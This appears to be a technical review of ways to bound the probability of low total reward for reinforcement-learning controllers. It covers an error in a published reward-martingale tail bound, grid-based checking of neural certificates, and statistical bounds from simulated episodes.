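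Changing the constants would not make the one-step form a valid bound. In the coin game with a random ending, the probability of a total of −c or less is about 0.56 × 0.817ᶜ for every positive whole number c. For any positive β and γ, β·exp(−γc²) falls faster than that for large c, so it eventually drops below the true probability.

Simulation doesn't always reveal the error. For the failing controller with c = 10, d = 50 and w = 50, the one-step formula gives exp(−1.28), or 27.8%, which happens to be above the true 18.3%, so the bound would look valid and fairly tight in a simulation. Agreement with simulation on a few systems is therefore weak evidence for the formula. The same caution applies to the tail bounds that Zhi and colleagues plot for their benchmarks.

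### Errors in the constants

Zhi and colleagues also misstate the range of a one-step change in Y. They take m as the largest one-step change in h and place each change in Y between −m + r_max and m + r_max, where r_max is the largest reward. The lower end should use the smallest reward, r_min, which makes the width 2m + r_max − r_min instead of 2m. The two widths agree in CartPole and MountainCar, which give the same reward at every step. In the coin game, h is always 0, so m is 0 and the printed interval contains only the point 1, although half of all tosses change Y by −1.

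Their definition of m covers only steps without sensor error, and this gap matters here too because it allows m = 0 for the failing controller. The printed formula would then divide by zero, and if we take the exponential to be 0, the bound on P(R ≤ 10) could be as small as we like. If m covers every possible error, it becomes 50 and the interval has width 100. That is safe, but the inequality needs a width of only 50, because the actual changes are +1 when the controller survives and −49 when it fails.

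The last line of the proof rewrites the bound as α + β·exp(−γc²), which is also how the theorem appears in the main text. For the lower tail, the printed constants are α = a·exp(−b·n\*), β = exp(4d²/w²) and γ = 2/w². Whenever c lies between 0 and d, the second term is

exp((4d² − 2c²)/w²),

and since c² is less than d², this is greater than 1. It therefore gives no information for exactly the thresholds that matter in a problem with positive rewards. For the failing controller and c = 10 it equals about 50, as an upper limit on a probability.

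The expansion can be invalid when rewards are negative. The expanded expression must be at least as large as the original, but when d is negative this holds only if c ≥ 1.5d. Suppose h gives a lower bound of −120 on a MountainCar controller's mean reward. For thresholds below −180, the expanded expression is smaller than the original, so it doesn't follow from the previous line, even ignoring the missing factor n. The line before the expansion avoids both problems and is the one to use once its n and w are corrected.

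The theorem is still true as worded in the main text, because it requires only that positive constants α, β and γ exist, derived from the system, the concentration property and h. Any probability is at most 1, so α = 1 satisfies the inequality for every system. But the proof fails, and so do the constants that would make the theorem informative. The theorem on the mean reward doesn't depend on this argument and holds with the corrections from the previous section.

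There is no sign of a correction in the public record. Zhi and colleagues submitted the preprint on 15 December 2023, and its entry lists no later revision. The conference's entry for the paper, published in March 2024, lists no erratum. *Formal Verification of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, a tutorial by three of the four authors (Zhi, Wang and Zhang, 2026), presents reward martingales alongside barrier certificates, which separate safe starting states from unsafe ones. Its abstract describes reward martingales as a rigorous foundation for reasoning about how perturbations affect rewards, and mentions neither tail bounds nor a correction. The repair is short and leaves the certificate h unchanged, so anyone with a valid h, a proven step width and a bound on the termination time can compute the corrected number.

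### Rare large drops

For the failing controller, the corrected bound is valid but nearly useless. Let h be 50 while the controller runs and 0 after it fails, so that d = 50. Each step adds 1 to Y if the controller survives and subtracts 49 if it fails, which makes w = 50. Every step earns 1, so an episode that collects at most 10 has at most ten steps, and the termination term drops out. The bound is

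P(R ≤ 10) ≤ exp(−2 × 40²/(10 × 50²)) = exp(−0.128) ≈ 88%,

against a true value of 18.3%. Other thresholds fare no better.

| Threshold c | Exact P(R ≤ c) | Corrected bound with n = c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 72.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 88.0% |
| 25 | 39.7% | 98.0% |

The bound is loose because the inequality depends only on the width of the interval of possible changes at each step, not on how often the extreme changes occur. It must therefore hold even for the most variable step with a width of 50, which takes each endpoint of the interval with probability 1/2 and has a variance of 50²/4 = 625. The controller's actual step is +1 in 98% of cases and −49 in the other 2%, which gives a variance of 49, about a thirteenth as much.

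Making the controller safer barely lowers the bound. If it fails with probability one in a million per step, its mean reward is a million and the true chance of collecting at most 10 falls to 0.001%. But h now drops by a million at failure, so w grows along with d, and the bound is still 81.9%. Changing the value of h in the running state to A doesn't help either, because the bound is then exp(−0.2·(1 − 10/A)²), which stays above exp(−0.2), or 81.9%, however large A is.

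A sharper inequality can tighten the bound without changing h. Hoeffding's original theorem also uses the position of zero within the interval of possible changes. *The triangle-free process* (2008), a paper on random graphs, states the theorem for supermartingales. Applying this version to −Y lowers the bound for the failing controller from 88% to 43%. Freedman's inequality, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents alongside Azuma–Hoeffding, replaces the squared widths with the variances of the steps and adds a term for the largest step.

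The simple bound works better when failure builds up gradually. In CartPole, a wrong observation can make the controller push the cart the wrong way for at most one step, and the two possible next states are close together. If h changes smoothly, the spread w at any one state can be much smaller than the total drop from a balanced pole to a fallen one. With a 500-step limit and the step counter in the state, a 5% tail bound requires a gap d − c of about 27·w. If d = 450 and w = 5, the bound proves that at most 5% of episodes collect 313 or less. If w = 20 with the same d, the required gap is about 550, so the method can't prove a 5% bound for any threshold above 0.

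## Training a neural reward martingale and checking it everywhere

The corrected tail bound needs a lower reward martingale h that satisfies its one-step condition at every state. The failing controller had only one running state to check, but CartPole has infinitely many, and nobody knows a formula for a suitable h. Zhi and colleagues therefore train a neural network as h. They check the condition at grid points, adding a margin to it to cover the states in between. This margin, called the slack here, grows with the steepness of h, and on CartPole it can be many times larger than the reward for a step.

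### The training loop

The loop follows a design that Lechner and colleagues used for ranking supermartingales. A learner trains a candidate network, and a verifier either proves that it satisfies the conditions or returns counterexamples, the states where the check failed. The controller itself stays fixed. For reward martingales the loop runs as follows:

1. Lay a grid on the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates.
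2. Train h on the grid points.
3. Check the bounds at terminal states and the one-step condition elsewhere.
4. If both checks pass, return h. Otherwise reduce τ by a fixed amount ξ, build the finer grid, add the counterexamples and train again.
5. After 60 minutes without success, return "unknown".

Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses. The first penalizes values of h outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 at terminal grid points. The second penalizes violations of the one-step condition, including the slack. This second loss estimates the average of h at the next state from a sample of sensor errors, so a loss of zero doesn't prove that the condition holds, and the verifier has to use guaranteed bounds on the average instead.

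The third loss tightens the bounds. Without it, a network could satisfy the conditions with a uselessly low lower bound. Zhi and colleagues simulate 200 episodes and penalize a lower martingale if its value at a starting state is more than 0.1 below the lowest total reward, and an upper one if its value there is more than 0.1 above the highest. These targets are loose. In 200 episodes of the failing controller, the lowest total is almost always 1 and the highest is about 290 on average, so bounds of 1 and 290 would usually incur almost no penalty, although the true mean is 50. The simulated totals affect only the training, so an unlucky sample can loosen the bounds but cannot make them false.

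Lechner and colleagues also penalize steepness in the network, because it increases the slack. Zhi and colleagues have no such term in their loss, though they do use weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

### From grid points to all states

The argument uses the Lipschitz constants of h, the dynamics f and the controller π, written L_h, L_f and L_π. Take any state s and a grid point g within τ of it. Moving from g to s changes h by at most τ·L_h. For the same sensor error, it changes the action by at most τ·L_π, so the state and action together change by at most τ·(1 + L_π). The dynamics magnify this by at most L_f, and h magnifies the result by at most L_h. Adding the two changes in h gives

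slack = τ·L_h·(1 + L_f·(1 + L_π)).

Write g′ for the random next state after g. For a lower reward martingale, the check at each grid point is

E[h(g′)] ≥ h(g) − r_min + slack,

where r_min is the smallest reward that any step can earn. For an upper one it is E[h(g′)] ≤ h(g) − r_max − slack. If the check passes at g, the original one-step condition holds at every state within τ of g.

The printed theorem has a small gap at the boundary. It requires the check only at non-terminal grid points, so no check covers a state just short of termination if all the grid points near it are terminal. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) certifies that a system reaches a target without entering an unsafe region. It avoids this gap by checking every grid cell that overlaps the area where its condition must hold.

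Bounds that use r_min and r_max are especially loose when rewards are rare. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps on average, with a reward of 100 on reaching the goal and 0 at every earlier step, so the total is always 100. With r_max = 100 at every step, the upper bound can't be below 5,000, and with r_min = 0, the lower bound can't be above 0. Bounding the reward separately in each cell would remove most of this looseness.

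Zhi and colleagues observe that a network with a finite Lipschitz constant has limited one-step changes, but a tail bound from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality also requires a numerical value for that limit, the step width w. The verifier can calculate one on the same grid. At each grid point, it bounds the spread of h over the possible next states, then adds 2τ·L_h·L_f·(1 + L_π) to cover the neighbouring states. If the reward varies with the noise, the reward's spread must be added too.

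### The slack on CartPole

Suppose we want to prove that a CartPole controller keeps the pole up for at least 100 steps on average. Then h must be at least 100 higher at the starting state than at any terminal state. The pole's 12° limit is 0.209 radians, so from a start at rest, upright and in the centre, the nearest terminal state is about 0.209 away, and L_h must be at least 100/0.209, or about 477. L_f is at least 1, because shifting the cart sideways shifts its next position by the same amount. Even if L_π were 0, the grid width of 0.02 that Zhi and colleagues used for CartPole would give a slack of at least

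0.02 × 477 × (1 + 1) ≈ 19,

while each step earns only 1.

No network can pass the check with this slack. To pass, the average next value of h would have to be at least 18 higher than the current value at every grid point. But some grid point lies within 0.02 of the state where h is highest, and h at that grid point is at most about 9.5 below its maximum. The average next value from that point would have to exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

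The check can pass on CartPole only if τ·L_h·L_f·(1 + L_π) is at most 1, so a steeper h makes it harder to pass. The certified lower bound on the mean therefore can't exceed the distance from the start to the nearest terminal state, divided by τ. In Gymnasium's units this is 0.209/0.02, or about 10 steps.

MountainCar has a similar problem. At the published grid width of 0.01, some grid point has a speed of at most 0.01. In one step from there, the car's position and velocity change by at most 0.017 in total, so h can rise by at most 0.017·L_h. Every step earns −1, so the check for a lower bound requires h to rise by at least 1 + 0.02·L_h, which no function can do.

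Zhi and colleagues nevertheless report lower bounds for MountainCar at this width. Either they rescaled the coordinates, which changes all these distances, or their software checked a weaker condition than the printed theorem. They mention no rescaling and do not give the range of states they covered for CartPole, so readers cannot confirm from the paper that the certificates are valid.

### Averaging over the sensor noise

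At each grid point, the verifier computes a guaranteed bound on E[h(g′)]. For a general neural-network controller, it divides the range of the sensor error into cells, bounds h(g′) within each cell, and sums these bounds, weighting each by its cell's probability.

Interval bound propagation gives the bounds within a cell. It starts with an interval for each input and computes, layer by layer, an interval guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. These bounds are valid but can be loose, because the method doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. For example, if two neurons both equal an input x between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Cutting the input range into ten equal cells shrinks this to ±0.1 in each cell.

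Lechner and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum. At 100 random states, they computed the upper bound with up to about 2,500 cells and compared it with the average over 1,000 sampled next states. The bound approached the average as the number of cells grew, and was already close with a modest number. Zhi and colleagues list 10 cells among their settings.

Both papers weight the cells by volume. For an upper bound on the average, they use the largest cell's volume for every cell. A lower reward martingale needs a lower bound, for which Zhi and colleagues use the smallest cell's volume. Volume equals probability only if the noise is uniform on a region of volume 1. Uniform noise of radius 0.2 on CartPole's four variables fills a region of volume 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, so the weights would add up to 0.0256 instead of 1. Lechner and colleagues describe a transformation for unbounded noise that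 replaces each noise value with its percentile, which makes the noise uniform on a region of volume 1. The formula is then correct for cells of equal size. Badings and colleagues weight each cell by its probability, which is simpler and always safe.

Zhi and colleagues also compute the average exactly, without interval bounds, for controllers trained by methods that divide the state space into boxes and assign one action to each box. The probability of an action is then the probability that the noisy observation falls in one of its boxes. Suppose the true angle is 0.01, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and the controller pushes right when the observed angle is positive and left otherwise. The controller pushes right with probability 54%, so E[h(g′)] is 0.54 times h after a push to the right plus 0.46 times h after a push to the left.

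### Controllers that switch between actions

The slack formula assumes that a small change in the observation causes only a small change in the action. The CartPole and MountainCar controllers violate this because they are deep Q-networks, which score each action and take the one with the highest score. Where two actions tie for the highest score, an arbitrarily small change in the observation can switch the action from left to right, so L_π is infinite. The network's weights give a finite Lipschitz constant for the scores, but not for the action. Controllers that assign one action to each box, including those for B1 and B2, have the same problem at the box edges.

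Sensor noise can repair the argument, because the check only needs the average over the noise to change smoothly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every variable, moving the true state by 0.02 changes the probability of each action by at most 8 percentage points. With uniform noise of radius 0.2, the limit is 5 points. A valid slack for the Gaussian case is therefore

τ·L_h·(1 + L_f) + 0.08·D,

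where L_f now covers changes in the state under a fixed action, and D is the largest difference in h between the next states that different actions produce. With the standard CartPole constants, a push to the left and a push to the right lead to states about 0.98 apart, so the new term can be as large as 0.078·L_h, about four times τ·L_h. The repair is sound but makes the check harder to pass, and it doesn't work without noise.

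### Computing times and grid sizes

Zhi and colleagues ran their experiments on a workstation with a 32-core processor. The table gives the total time in seconds to train and check one certificate. "Network" means a controller trained on the continuous states, and "boxes" means one that assigns an action to each box.

| System and noise | Upper, network | Upper, boxes | Lower, network | Lower, boxes |
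|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, Gaussian, 0.1 | 2,076 | 1,663 | 2,302 | 1,987 |
| CartPole, uniform, 0.2 | 1,427 | 1,310 | 1,658 | 1,616 |
| B1, Gaussian, 0.3 | 623 | 546 | 1,036 | 670 |
| B1, uniform, 0.5 | 647 | 577 | 1,225 | 856 |

Zhi and colleagues credit the exact average with time savings of up to 35%. That figure is for the lower bound on B1 with Gaussian noise, while the savings on CartPole are between 3% and 20%. The comparison also uses two different controllers, which may account for some of the difference. The times exclude the separate proof that episodes end.

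With a starting grid width of τ = 0.04, the loop ran out of time on CartPole, B1 and B2. Zhi and colleagues explain that a finer grid provides more training data. Another possible explanation is that the slack, which is proportional to τ, was too large. On CartPole, the loop reduced τ by only 0.001 per round and completed two rounds in the hour, so τ stayed close to 0.04. The MountainCar results fit this explanation well. Starting at τ = 0.014 and reducing it by 0.002 per round, the loop succeeded in its third round, at τ = 0.010, after 3,484 seconds. Starting at 0.010, it succeeded in the first round, after 1,240 seconds.

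One row in the appendix probably contains a copying error. For B1 with Gaussian noise and a network controller, it lists 898 seconds of training, 529 of checking and 1,427 in total. The main table lists 570, 53 and 623 for that case, and has the appendix row's three figures under CartPole with uniform noise.

The number of grid points in CartPole depends on the range of states. The position runs from −2.4 to 2.4 and the angle from −0.209 to 0.209, but the two velocities have no limits, so somebody has to choose them. Suppose both run from −2 to 2. To keep every state within 0.02 of a grid point, the points can be at most 0.01 apart in each of the four directions, which gives

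480 × 42 × 400 × 400 ≈ 3.2 billion points.

The published checking times for CartPole, 409 to 918 seconds, would then mean checking 3.5 to 7.9 million points per second. That is fast for a network with about 81,000 weights, so the actual grid may have had fewer points. A lower bound of 100 steps would need a grid width of at most 0.0021 in these units, and about 27 trillion points.

The system can also leave the chosen range. If we treat this as the end of the episode and rewards are positive, the total reward can only shrink, so a lower bound remains valid for the real system, but an upper bound may not.

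In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, the same group (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the grid method again for barrier certificates, which bound the probability of entering an unsafe region. Each certificate took about 1,060 to 3,510 seconds on CartPole. They kept the same Lipschitz assumption for a controller with discrete actions. They also tried a weaker condition that lets the certificate rise slightly in a single step as long as its average doesn't rise over two steps. This cut the time by about 25% on average, but the resulting bound on the failure probability is at least twice the certificate's starting value, instead of equal to it.

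### Errors in the model

The certificate covers only the dynamics and noise in the model, but extra slack can allow for some model error. If the real next state is always within ε of the modelled one, adding ε·L_h to the slack keeps the proof valid. This addition is large when h is steep. For the CartPole target of 100 steps, an error of 0.001 requires 0.48 more slack per step, almost half of each step's reward.

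Errors in the noise distribution also matter. If h ranges over 100 units and the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the average of h at the next state can be off by 1, which is the whole reward for a step.

Treating time as a series of steps can also introduce error. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) compare a noisy quantity that decays continuously at a rate of 1/2 with the obvious step-by-step version, which removes half of the quantity at each step. After one time unit, the average is 61% of its starting value in the continuous version and 50% in the step-by-step version, so a proof about the step-by-step version does not necessarily hold for the continuous one. They therefore replace the expected change over a step with an expected rate of change, which depends on the first and second derivatives of the certificate. Their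 certificates bound the probability that the system reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states and then stays in the target.

### Finer bounds and larger networks

The limit of about 10 steps on CartPole arises because the slack uses one worst-case steepness for the whole state space. A smooth h is almost flat near its highest point, so bounds computed separately for each cell can be much tighter there. Neustroev and colleagues compute such bounds by applying interval bound propagation to each cell. They split only the cells that fail, halving them in every direction. One round of checking took 15 seconds on average for an inverted pendulum and 21 seconds for a random process from finance, both with two state variables.

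Linear bound propagation tightens the bounds within a cell by bounding each neuron above and below with linear functions of the input instead of constants. Two neurons that both equal x then cancel exactly when subtracted. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend the method to a network's derivatives and refine the cells where the bounds are too loose. They verified larger networks than earlier methods based on general-purpose logic solvers could handle. Their systems have no random noise, so using the method for reward martingales would also require averaging over sensor errors.

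Badings and colleagues make the certificate itself less steep by using its logarithm. The original certificate is a positive function that is at most 1 at the start, falls on average at every step, and is at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region, where p is the success probability to prove. For p = 99.9999%, this function has to rise from 1 to a million, but its logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, which lowers the minimum Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 72,000. With this change they could consistently verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%. Their learner also adjusts the controller during the loop, so the proof may apply to a different controller from the original.

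The logarithm doesn't help directly with reward martingales, because their one-step condition adds a reward to h instead of multiplying h by a factor. Two other ideas from the same paper carry over. The first is to refine the grid only where the check fails, and to stop once a violation at a grid point shows that the candidate itself is wrong. The second is to calculate tighter Lipschitz bounds by weighting each neuron by its effect on later layers and using the fact that a common type of neuron is partly linear. This lowers the bound from 10 to 4 in the paper's small worked example. But no calculation can bring L_h below the true steepness of h, so a check that uses a single constant for all states still has the ceiling on CartPole.

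None of these three methods has produced a bound on total reward. Refining only some of the cells helps when most of the state space is easy to check, but halving every cell along each dimension multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two state variables and by 16 with CartPole's four.

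## What simulated episodes alone can guarantee

Simulated episodes can bound the tail without the controller's weights, a formula for the dynamics or a certificate that isn't too steep, all of which the grid check needs. We run the controller for N episodes, count those with a cumulative reward of c or less, and find the largest P(R ≤ c) for which so small a count would not be surprising. The number of episodes needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables. The result is a confidence bound, not a certified one. Some certificates for smoothed policies rely on sampling in the same way.

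### The exact bound for one threshold

Fix c before running anything, and write p for P(R ≤ c). If the episodes are independent, the number k of low ones has a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the value u at which a count of k or fewer would have probability exactly δ:

P(Binomial(N, u) ≤ k) = δ.

The bound u is below the true p only when the count k is so small that, under p, a count of k or fewer has probability below δ. This happens in at most a fraction δ of batches, for every N and every p, with no approximation. The bound equals the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

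With no low episodes the equation reduces to (1 − u)ᴺ = δ. At 95% confidence, 200 clean episodes give u = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.49%. Two hundred is also the number of episodes that Zhi and colleagues simulate, so a run of that size can't establish a failure rate much below 1.5% even if nothing goes wrong. Smaller limits need many more episodes:

| Limit to prove at 95% confidence | Episodes needed if none is low | Episodes needed if one is low |
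|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million |

Suppose 37 out of 200 simulated episodes of the failing controller end with a total reward of at most 10. The estimated probability of this event is 18.5%, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 23.6%. The true probability is 18.3%. The corrected martingale bound for the same event was 88%, and Hoeffding's sharper inequality lowered it to 43%. For moderate probabilities, a few minutes of simulation can therefore give a much tighter bound than a proof, if a bound that holds only with a stated confidence is acceptable.

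Hoeffding's inequality gives 27.2% for the same 200 episodes, because it allows for the most variable case, p = ½, whatever the count. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with the Hoeffding-type bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. In statistical model checking, as verification researchers call this approach, a tool simulates a formal model many times and attaches a statistical guarantee to the answer.

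The textbook interval based on the normal distribution has no such guarantee. Its width is proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the share of low episodes among the N observed. After 200 episodes with no low ones, the interval therefore contains only 0%, yet a controller with a true rate of 1% produces such a run 13.4% of the time. Budde and colleagues surveyed current tools and found that many use intervals of this kind by default. Of the eight tools that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, five had a sound default.

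### A band for all thresholds

A single threshold is often not enough, since people want to see the whole distribution before they decide what counts as a bad episode. Let F(c) be P(R ≤ c) and F̂(c) the observed share of episodes that collect c or less. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

|F̂(c) − F(c)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) for every c at once.

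For 200 episodes at 95% confidence, the margin is 9.6 percentage points. If we want only upper limits on F, the 2 inside the logarithm disappears and the margin falls to 8.7 points, the same margin Hoeffding's inequality gives for one threshold. The failing controller's upper limit at c = 10 is then 27.2%, and we also get a valid upper limit at every other threshold.

The band's margin is the same at every threshold, so it bounds rare events poorly. Even with no low episodes, the one-sided band needs about 1.5 million episodes to prove that their probability is at most 1 in 1,000, about 500 times as many as Clopper–Pearson. When a few thresholds are enough, it is better to fix them in advance, split δ among them and apply Clopper–Pearson to each. Ten thresholds at 0.5% each keep the total error to at most 5%, and if none of 200 episodes falls below a threshold, the bound there is 2.6% instead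 of the band's 8.7%.

The band also bounds any summary that never falls when the whole distribution shifts upwards. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses it for quantiles and for the conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst share of outcomes. One of the paper's test models counts the draws needed to complete a set of coupons and has 17 billion states. From 1,000 runs, the paper bounds the 30% quantile between 10 and 11 draws and the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes between 7.28 and 9.21. For the mean, it could give only a lower limit, 11.82.

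Bounding a tail probability from simulated episodes takes fewer assumptions than bounding the mean. Each episode's total reward either falls below the threshold or doesn't, so the tail bound needs no assumption about the size of the rewards. A two-sided bound on the mean requires a known range, because a very rare and very large total can otherwise dominate the mean without appearing in the sample. In an example from Budde and colleagues with an outcome of probability 1 in 1,000, the 95% normal interval from 500 runs contained the true mean only 39% of the time, which is about the chance that 500 runs include the rare outcome at least once.

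### Choosing the threshold or the sample size too late

A Clopper–Pearson bound at one threshold fails in up to 5% of batches, and a bound at another threshold may fail in different batches. Computing the bound at every threshold and reporting the most favorable one can therefore raise the error rate well above 5%. The DKW band avoids this problem, as does a rule fixed in advance, even if the rule refers to the data. For example, the claim that a new episode has at most a 1.5% chance of collecting less than the lowest of 200 observed totals is correct for at least 95% of batches.

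Choosing when to stop based on the results can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a tester wants to prove a limit of 1 in 1,000 and runs 2,995 episodes. If none are low, the controller passes and the tester stops. If exactly one is low, the tester continues to 4,742 episodes, the number the table requires with one low episode, and the controller passes if no more are low. Each calculation is correct by itself, but a controller exactly at the limit passes this combined test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

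Tools that keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough have the same flaw. When Budde and colleagues tried this on 44 benchmark problems at a nominal confidence of 95%, the share of correct intervals fell as low as 72%. Only two of the ten tools that choose their own sample size used a sound method by default. The follow-up paper repairs the scheme by checking the interval's width only at planned stages. The number of runs grows with the square of the stage number. The error probabilities allowed at successive stages are δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, so the chance of any false interval stays below δ.

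### The simulator and the starting states

Simulating more episodes does not correct an error in the simulator. If a machine fails with probability 0.03 per step but is simulated at 0.02, its true tail probability of 26.3% already exceeds the 23.6% bound from 200 episodes. With more episodes, the bound looks more precise but settles towards 18.3%, even further below the true value.

A known limit on the simulator's error can be added to the bound. Here the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each of the first ten steps, so the chance of failing within ten steps can be off by at most ten percentage points. Adding ten points to 23.6% gives 33.6%, a bound that holds for the real machine. The correction grows with the number of steps, so the same error per step would make the bound useless for a 500-step episode.

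A reward martingale gives a bound for each starting state, while a batch of episodes gives an average over the starting states that the tester drew. A controller that always fails from one start in a thousand will usually pass a test of 200 episodes, then fail every time for a user who starts there. If deployment makes no starting state more than four times as likely as the test did, the tail probability is at most four times as large, so a 1.5% bound becomes 6%. Without some such limit, the test results don't carry over to deployment.

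### Episodes that share a task

Dependence between episodes can cause larger errors in a bound than an unlucky sample. Suppose a tester draws ten warehouses at random, runs a robot 100 times in each, and sees no low-reward episodes. Treating these as 1,000 independent episodes gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of low-reward episodes. But if the robot always earns a low reward in 10% of warehouses and never in the others, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the sample includes none of the bad warehouses and the tester reports a bound of 0.3% when the true rate is 10%.

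Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) deal with this setting in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, where a task is a whole environment, with its own dynamics and rewards, drawn from an unknown distribution. They explain that to bound the outcome of one future episode in a new task, the tester must draw a fresh task for every episode, and can then apply the ordinary bounds. Their own certificate bounds the probability that a new task's mean reward falls below a threshold B, but it doesn't bound the tail of the reward within a task.

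They start with a lower confidence bound on the mean reward of each sampled task, allowing each bound an error probability β. For rewards between a and b they compare three methods. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts (b − a)√(ln(1/β)/(2m)) from the average of m episodes. DKW replaces the largest totals, a share √(ln(2/β)/(2m)) of them, with the minimum a. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V and subtracts

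√(2V·ln(2/β)/m) + 7(b − a)·ln(2/β)/(3(m − 1)).

To see how they differ, suppose totals can lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000 but follow a bell curve around 500 with a standard deviation of 20. With β = 0.01%, the typical distance between the average and the proven lower bound is:

| Episodes per task | Hoeffding | DKW | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 215 | 121 | 242 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 38 | 26 |

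Schnitzer and colleagues found the same pattern on two simulated walking and running robots. DKW was often best with few episodes, while empirical Bernstein tended to be best with many. DKW was better than Hoeffding throughout.

Their main theorem uses the per-task bounds to guarantee that a minimum fraction of new tasks meet the threshold B, allowing for the chance that a few of the bounds are wrong. If all 200 sampled tasks have lower bounds above B, with β = 0.01% and 99% confidence overall, the guaranteed fraction is 92.8%. A shorter argument raises it to 97.7%. A task whose true mean is below B gets a lower bound below B with probability at least 1 − β, so we can apply Clopper–Pearson to the number of tasks with low bounds and divide the resulting upper limit by 1 − β to limit the fraction of tasks that miss the threshold.

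In the experiments, the certified safety levels stayed below those estimated from 10 million episodes per environment, as they should, and came close to them when most tasks were safe. The test tasks came from the same distribution as the certified ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave transfer from simulation to reality for future work.

### CORE-RL: one certificate for failures and one for the mean

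The most recent proposal, in *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026), is an acceptance test for buyers who receive a controller as a sealed program or an online service. The test adds noise to the observations and actions, runs 10,000 episodes at each noise setting, and issues two certificates. The reliability certificate is a Clopper–Pearson bound on the probability of failure, where an episode fails if it misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. The performance certificate is a Hoeffding lower bound on the mean reward. The test uses nine noise settings per controller and divides the 10% error allowance by nine so that all the bounds hold simultaneously.

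On a task where a simulated robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, one controller failed in 10.9% of episodes under mild action noise, with a certified upper bound of 11.6%, which is tight enough to be informative. The same 10,000 episodes had a mean reward of 26.45, but the certified lower bound on the mean was −273.54. The gap of 300 results from assuming a range of 20,000 for the total reward, about 750 times the mean. Cutting the gap to 10 would take 900 times as many episodes. On a walking robot with a mean reward of 2,881, the same gap of 300 left a useful bound of 2,581.

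Neither reward figure bounds the tail, but the episodes already collected could do so without any further simulation. If the buyer defines failure as a total reward of c or less, the reliability certificate becomes a bound on P(R ≤ c), which doesn't depend on the range of 20,000.

Their test allowed a failure probability of at most 5%. On the goal-reaching task without noise, only one of four controllers passed, with 2.9% failures and a bound of 3.3%. Gaussian sensor noise at the 0.05 setting raised its failures to 39%. GS and colleagues present the passing noise settings as a safe operating region, but the statistics cover only the grid points they tested, and extending the guarantee to the settings in between requires a further argument. Each certificate also applies to only one trained network, not to others that the same training method might produce.

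### Simulating rare failures more often

Ordinary simulation requires a great many episodes even when failures are far more common than one in a million. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a robot controller that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. At that rate, it takes on average about 2,800 episodes to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

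Importance sampling makes low-reward episodes more common in simulation and then corrects for the change. The simulator draws its noise from a different distribution, called the proposal. Each low-reward episode gets a weight equal to its probability under the real noise divided by its probability under the proposal, and every other episode gets a weight of zero. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the probability of a low-reward episode, as long as the proposal can produce every kind of low-reward episode that the real noise can.

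The safer controller from before fails with probability one in a million per step, so P(R ≤ 10) is about 1 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation needs about 10 million episodes to estimate this with a standard error of 10%. If we simulate with a failure probability of 0.1 per step instead, about 70 episodes are enough. No weight can exceed 2.6 in 100,000, so Hoeffding's inequality also applies, and 1,000 episodes typically give a 95% confidence bound of 1.1 in 100,000. However, computing the weights requires the exact noise distribution, so the environment is no longer a black box.

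Real controllers are harder to test because nobody knows in advance which noise will make them fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) uses related but less robust agents, which fail more often, to learn which conditions are likely to cause failures, and it reuses data from training. On humanoid control and simulated driving, this method found failures and estimated their rates several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary simulation, in minutes to hours instead of days.

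Long episodes make the estimate unreliable because the weights multiply from step to step. If the average squared weight is 1.05 for one step, it reaches about 40 billion after 500 independent steps, and a handful of episodes then dominate the estimate. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a proposal that depends on the current state, using methods that resemble reinforcement learning. They combine several proposals to avoid missing separate kinds of failure.

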